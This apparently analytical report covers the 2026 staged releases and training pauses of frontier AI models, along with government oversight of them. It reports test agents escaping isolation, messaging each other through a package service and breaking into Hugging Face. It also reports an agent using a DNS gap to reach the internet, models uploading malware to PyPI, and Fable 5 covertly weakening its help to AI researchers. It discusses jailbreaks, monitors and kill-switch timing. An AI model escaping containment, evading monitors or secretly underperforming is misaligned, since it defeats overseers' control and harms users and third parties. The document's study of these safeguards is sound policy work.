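The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models belong in it. The director bases the decision on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity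 agency. The government may share its assessments with developers, but the public can't see the tests or the threshold for inclusion.

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

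Some news reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, described the 30 days as a review before public release. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and partners then had exclusive access for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the two stages would take 43 days. This needn't delay a release by the full 43 days, because a developer could do its own testing during that time.

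The same section says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new AI models, so a developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule in the order. But the government has other powers, and it used one ten days later.

### Fable 5, on sale for three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

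According to Anthropic, the difference was a new set of classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent altogether, and aimed to make them so slow and difficult that it could catch them in time. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it spot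 attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic also deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests. A classifier that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some that look slightly safer than they are. With a wide safety margin, a small failure of the safeguards would usually let through something harmless. This inconvenienced ordinary users, especially biologists, because the model initially passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

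On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to Fortune (2026), the ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

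The government acted after learning of a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had not explained the security concern in detail, and Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify recalling a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model, because every safeguard in use has some weakness.

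The government had a reason to act quickly. If the safeguards had failed, each day of waiting would have left a very capable hacking tool in public hands, and foreign governments could have been among its users. An unnecessary order could be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. That reasoning supports a short emergency suspension better than one that lasted almost three weeks.

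### Terms of the return

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had trained another classifier in the meantime, which would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were probably not as weak as the directive implied.

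Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to terms that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The Commerce Department had used export controls, which in practice meant that Anthropic could not sell its main product until officials agreed. The word "approve" seems to conflict with an order, signed four weeks earlier, that disclaimed any mandatory clearance, but there was no legal contradiction because the department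 had not used that order.

The dispute had been partly about how serious a weakness must be before anyone acts on it, and no agreed scale existed. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting one that would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what other tools can already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
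- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

A technique that is easy to find but gives an attacker nothing new would score high on the last question and low on the first. The scale would help a company and a government identify where they disagree, but it wouldn't set the score that should trigger a recall. The companies whose products it would be used to assess are also writing it.

Anthropic narrowed some of Fable 5's safeguards later in the summer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The update let Fable 5 help users with everyday matters such as understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results.

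### GPT-5.6 for twenty customers

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launch, and the government asked the company to begin with a small group. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, the same day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5. The framework in the executive order was not due for another five weeks.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers got access. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first, and The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that it had approved each name individually. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether officials were only told who the customers were or could also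 reject some.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models in its series, did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty and the model's greater abilities as reasons for a phased release.

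The restriction also covered the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which the public had been using for two months, so its general ability was not new. But all three models did better at cyberattack tasks when given more time to reason, which may have been a reason to hold Terra back.

OpenAI used the preview to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. For riskier requests, a classifier could pause the model's answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. That can slow or block legitimate security work, which often looks like an attack at first. With about 20 organisations taking part, the preview could reveal these interruptions if they were frequent. OpenAI relied on outside testers and more than 700,000 processor hours of automated attacks to look for ways around the safeguards.

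OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an anonymous source, quoted by Axios, who said the Commerce Department had approved the wider release after more government testing. The government had not confirmed this publicly.

### Google's turn

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). It first gave the model, without the usual cybersecurity restrictions, to a select group of defenders in its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world.

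Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as examples of the defenders Google wants to help before new threats arrive. Anthropic reasoned the same way in April. By September, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling highly capable models to the public, so withholding Argon could do less to keep such skills from attackers.

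Google planned to admit paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers next, but at first gave no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). The general launch took 13 days, as it had for GPT-5.6. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the model as generally available on 13 October, alongside a separate version called Cyber Permissive. Google was now restricting what the model would do for different users instead of restricting the model as a whole, as had happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

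### Who should choose the first users

Each of these cases required a decision about which organisations counted as defenders. The companies made the first decisions themselves, and the executive order proposed that the government take part in such decisions.

The administration's case rests on national security. Its order says that advanced AI creates new risks that agencies must address together, and that the best technology should reach the country's defences quickly. Intelligence agencies may know which systems hostile states are probing, which a developer can't easily find out. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. None of these is an obvious launch partner for an AI company. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the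 distribution of repairs, so that defenders don't all report the same flaw while missing others.

OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 preview as a short-term step, but wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It argued that vetting keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and foreign partners, and from many of the defenders it is supposed to help. This is a fair point about a list of 20, since far more than 20 organisations run important systems. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making this argument, because it loses sales when its releases are delayed.

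Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It said the June directive met none of these conditions. After the controls ended, it again called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

Without published rules, officials could also favour companies they like or exclude those that criticise them. The executive order states the purpose of trusted partners but no criteria for choosing them. It creates no legal rights against the government, so a company left off the list couldn't use the order to challenge that decision. There is no evidence of favouritism in the GPT-5.6 release, but OpenAI didn't name the partners or explain how they were chosen in its announcement, so outsiders had little chance of noticing any.

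Companies could also show favouritism when they choose who gets early access. Two of Anthropic's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. Three others, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes its trusted group as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, so an organisation that wants early access has a reason to become a customer. Both lists also have innocent explanations. Large technology companies maintain much of the world's critical software, and a developer can monitor its own customers more easily than other organisations.

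The commercial benefits to the developers are harder to judge. Calling a model too dangerous for the public attracts attention, as Altman complained. Fable 5 also came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales to the public, and its free credits were worth far more than a typical advertising campaign. The flaws it announced in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux were real, regardless of what it gained from the announcement.

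Another restriction on Fable 5 was harder to defend. The system card disclosed that the model would identify requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Researchers accused Anthropic of secret sabotage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the covert part within about a day of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to stop limiting such requests altogether. The restriction affected people including Anthropic's competitors, and because it was hidden, they could have mistaken deliberately worse answers for the model's best work.

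Government vetting could also affect free speech, because people use language models to research, write and publish as well as to search for software flaws. If officials can decide which customers get the best model, they could delay access for a newspaper that is investigating them, or make a developer reluctant to criticise the government while it waits for approval. Vetting people only for exploit-writing and similar skills would reduce this danger by leaving everyone else free to use the rest of the model. The June directive instead cut off foreign nationals from every use of Fable 5, including the many unrelated to security.

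In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and government might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, but it would need enough technical staff to judge applicants quickly. On 6 October, Anthropic took a smaller step by expanding its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work, including access to Mythos 5.1, instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

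## Pauses, internal stages and whether staging works, autumn 2026

The previews of spring and summer 2026 limited who could use a finished model. In July, before they had any customers, OpenAI models being tested inside the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some of their training, and the debate about staging had moved from public launches to what developers do with a model before launch.

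### OpenAI's two pauses

The July test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agent that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how the agents got out. They were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through that service. On 4 July the service became unstable and stopped working, and the next day OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident.

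In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, having concluded on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development at that point, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

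The next pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September, an agent in training was searching for information as part of a task. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the API kept running. OpenAI abandoned the agent's training run, even though the reward system already penalised such escapes.

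OpenAI's monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. At 30 seconds a step, an agent could take 300 steps in that time. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Either this alert was classed as less serious or staff missed the deadline.

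OpenAI has since built a central system, called Control Room, that cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. People may still take a long time to decide whether to give the order, but work now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI also ended internet access during frontier training.

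These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It divides a model's life into three stages, with different protections at each.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed-off environment | Isolation and monitoring |
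| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits. It also replays recorded programming jobs from inside the company to see how the new model behaves, and tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it.

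Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Reviewers also re-examine the warnings that monitors raised during staff use. The internal stage therefore partly serves as a limited preview, with employees as the first users.

OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the strictest isolation in research. Research models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use far larger teams of agents than customers do, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually.

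Staff use may be the hardest stage to make safe. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls moving the model out of isolation a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. An agent that can edit OpenAI's code might be able to weaken the software that monitors it.

### What a safety case has to show

OpenAI's September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risks are acceptable. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of past incidents.

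Suppose a developer claims that agents in a training run cannot seriously harm anyone outside the company. It could support this by arguing that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors will notice if they do, and that staff can stop them in time. Its evidence might include tests in which strong models try to break out, the share of staged escapes that the monitors caught, and timed tests of the off switch. The developer would also need to explain why earlier escapes could not happen again.

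If each of the three protections failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But one fault can defeat several protections. In July, for example, the same package service let the agents both communicate with each other and reach the internet. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the protections don't share a weakness, which is harder to get than evidence that each works separately.

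A safety case can also miss a kind of failure nobody thought of. OpenAI tightened its isolation over the summer, but the agent still found the DNS gap in September. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think a promise to write a good safety case is easier to game than a numerical limit.

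### What Anthropic delayed

In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause. It cited a 186-page risk report and said its safeguards were sufficient as long as they held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay.

Amodei's own words, quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), show that Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, so customers would have to wait well beyond January for the finished model. News reports disagreed about what the company had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated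 the six weeks as a delay to a release, while the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned only a paused release.

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some launches slipped as a result. The six weeks apply only to Anthropic's pause in training, not to the pause in releases.

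Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens already moved.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real change, because engineers working on security aren't making the next model more capable. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much.

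### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve their successors. AI companies already do this to some extent, and METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

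The proposed law would make developers wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has started with a voluntary version that lasts 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step.

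The waiting period is a kind of staged release inside the company, because it holds back one powerful use of a model while allowing others. Fourteen days is barely enough for METR to measure a time horizon, and leaves too little time for anyone to act on the result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave at least six weeks to act.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these waits would slow AI development. Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

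| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. By contrast, the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when pretraining starts.

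The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait Anthropic offers for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, which would make the waits total 12 weeks.

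Häggström wants developers to stop. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume slowly only if that failed. Their dispute depends mostly on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, delaying each model by a few weeks won't be enough.

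### How much time a preview buys

A limited preview gives defenders time before attackers can get the same abilities without restrictions. That time ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, since anyone can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how long that takes.

Suppose an open-weight model catches up six or seven months after the first defenders get access. The margin is the time left after the preview ends, when the public can use the model, but only through the developer's safeguards. In the table, six months is 183 days and seven is 213.

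| Release | Preview | Margin with a 6-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon | 13 days | 170 days | 200 days |
| A 30-day government review, then a 13-day preview | 43 days | 140 days | 170 days |
| Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 came out | 63 days | 120 days | 150 days |

If open-weight developers are six months behind, a 13-day preview covers only about 7% of the time defenders have. The rest comes after the public launch, and its length depends on how far behind those developers are.

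If repairing a flaw and getting users to install the fix takes 90 days, even the longest of these previews is too short for defenders to finish. They can finish before an open-weight model catches up if they find the flaw in the first 93 to 123 days. For much of that time, the developer's safeguards have to keep attackers from using the public version. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, so defenders can't count on having until an open-weight model catches up.

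The margin could be shorter for other reasons. On general benchmarks, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If the lag is 91 days, a 63-day preview would leave a margin of 28 days. Another company may release a similar model sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. And if someone stole a model's weights, the margin could disappear at once, which is one reason for Anthropic to improve the security of its weights before training a stronger model.

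### What the previews achieved

The best evidence for previews is the number of flaws that early users found, including the more than 10,000 critical ones that members of Project Glasswing had reported by June. But reports are weaker evidence than repairs. If half of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed before Fable 5 came out, attackers who got past its safeguards could still have found the other 5,000. Defenders might also have found some of the same flaws a few weeks later with a public model. To measure a preview's effect, researchers would need to know how many flaws early users repaired before the public launch, and how many of those an attacker could have found with the public version.

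Evidence about unapproved access and later misuse is weaker still. The known escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were by models and did not involve outsiders gaining access to a preview. Researchers reported the weakness that led to Fable 5's suspension, and the government's directive did not identify an attack that had used it. None of this shows that previews kept attackers out.

Victims may not notice an attack. In the summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real computers during cybersecurity tests and had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Beijing Business Today reports that two affected companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. A lack of reported attacks after a launch is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a company can miss an intrusion even when the model is not trying to hide it.

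OpenAI's experience with Astra is stronger evidence than its experience with GPT-2 that stages before launch can change a developer's decisions. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI suspected the model was Critical, paused some training and added monitoring. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, and at launch it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group. With GPT-2, OpenAI completed every planned stage without having to respond to a serious warning.

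### Rare failures and small groups

A small group of users may never see a rare failure. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three had reached real systems, or about one in 47,000. If failures occurred at random at that rate, a set of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of including one. Testers would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A product that handled a million similar jobs a day would have about 21 failures a day.

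These numbers are only a guide, because the escapes happened when a testing partner had set up its network wrongly, but they show why a preview without incidents doesn't prove that a model is safe. The best remedy is to expand access in many steps and keep monitoring at each one. If each group of users does ten times as many jobs as the last, a failure that occurs once in 47,000 jobs is likely to appear in the group doing 100,000, before a later group does ten million. OpenAI instead took GPT-5.6 from about 20 organisations to the public in one step.

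### Risk before any launch

The July break-in also shows that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models reached real organisations during tests. A longer customer preview would not have prevented any of these incidents, and might have made them more likely by keeping powerful models in testing for longer.

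Developers can reduce this risk by isolating internal tests better and letting fewer people and systems use the model until it has passed them. They cannot avoid the risk by skipping the tests, because they would then learn about dangerous behaviour from their customers. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before a developer trains each new frontier model and another before its staff use the model. The law would also let the government block the training or the staff use.

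### Developers as their own judges

Both companies still make most of these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. Those leaders are also responsible for sales and for competing with other developers. Anthropic's change of position between August and November shows how much depends on such judgements. Outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something new or was too confident earlier.

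Developers have begun to let outsiders see more. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own investigations of the July break-in. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

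Embedded assessors can check claims that nobody could test from outside, such as whether the monitors cover all internal use. But they work at OpenAI's invitation and have no legal power to stop a release. They may also find, as METR did at Anthropic, that the company considers the most important evidence too sensitive to publish. Lifland expects decisions about blocking models to be difficult and disputed, but still supports giving the government that power because companies have too much at stake to weigh the risks fairly.

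### Rivals that do not wait

A developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that competitors might struggle to agree.

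Any agreement needs something that every company can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think his proposal would help, but less than some other limits. They add that a company could game it, for example with a model that never used the letter "Z", which would have high perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

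Competition from China makes a purely American slowdown riskier, though perhaps less so than it first appears. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would help only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work. According to Amodei, the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A unilateral delay of several years would therefore probably erase it.

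### The bills before Congress

Voluntary pauses and reviews can end whenever a company changes its mind. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give the government a permanent role, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the publication Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

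| Proposal | Main backer | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican has backed it | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

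Schiff's MONITOR Act would change release decisions most directly. It would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model, whereas the June executive order let them choose whether to show the government a model in advance. Amodei had already argued in June that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do.

Approval before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But an American regulator couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing weights abroad, and a check at release would come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might notice such a problem earlier, since they would work inside the companies during training.

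The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would give developers a financial reason to prevent escapes, whether or not an evaluator was watching. Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed the regulations, but thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. A company cannot compensate people for a large enough disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it from risking one.

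Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best public models in cybersecurity, anyone could download one as capable as today's best about a year before those measures started.
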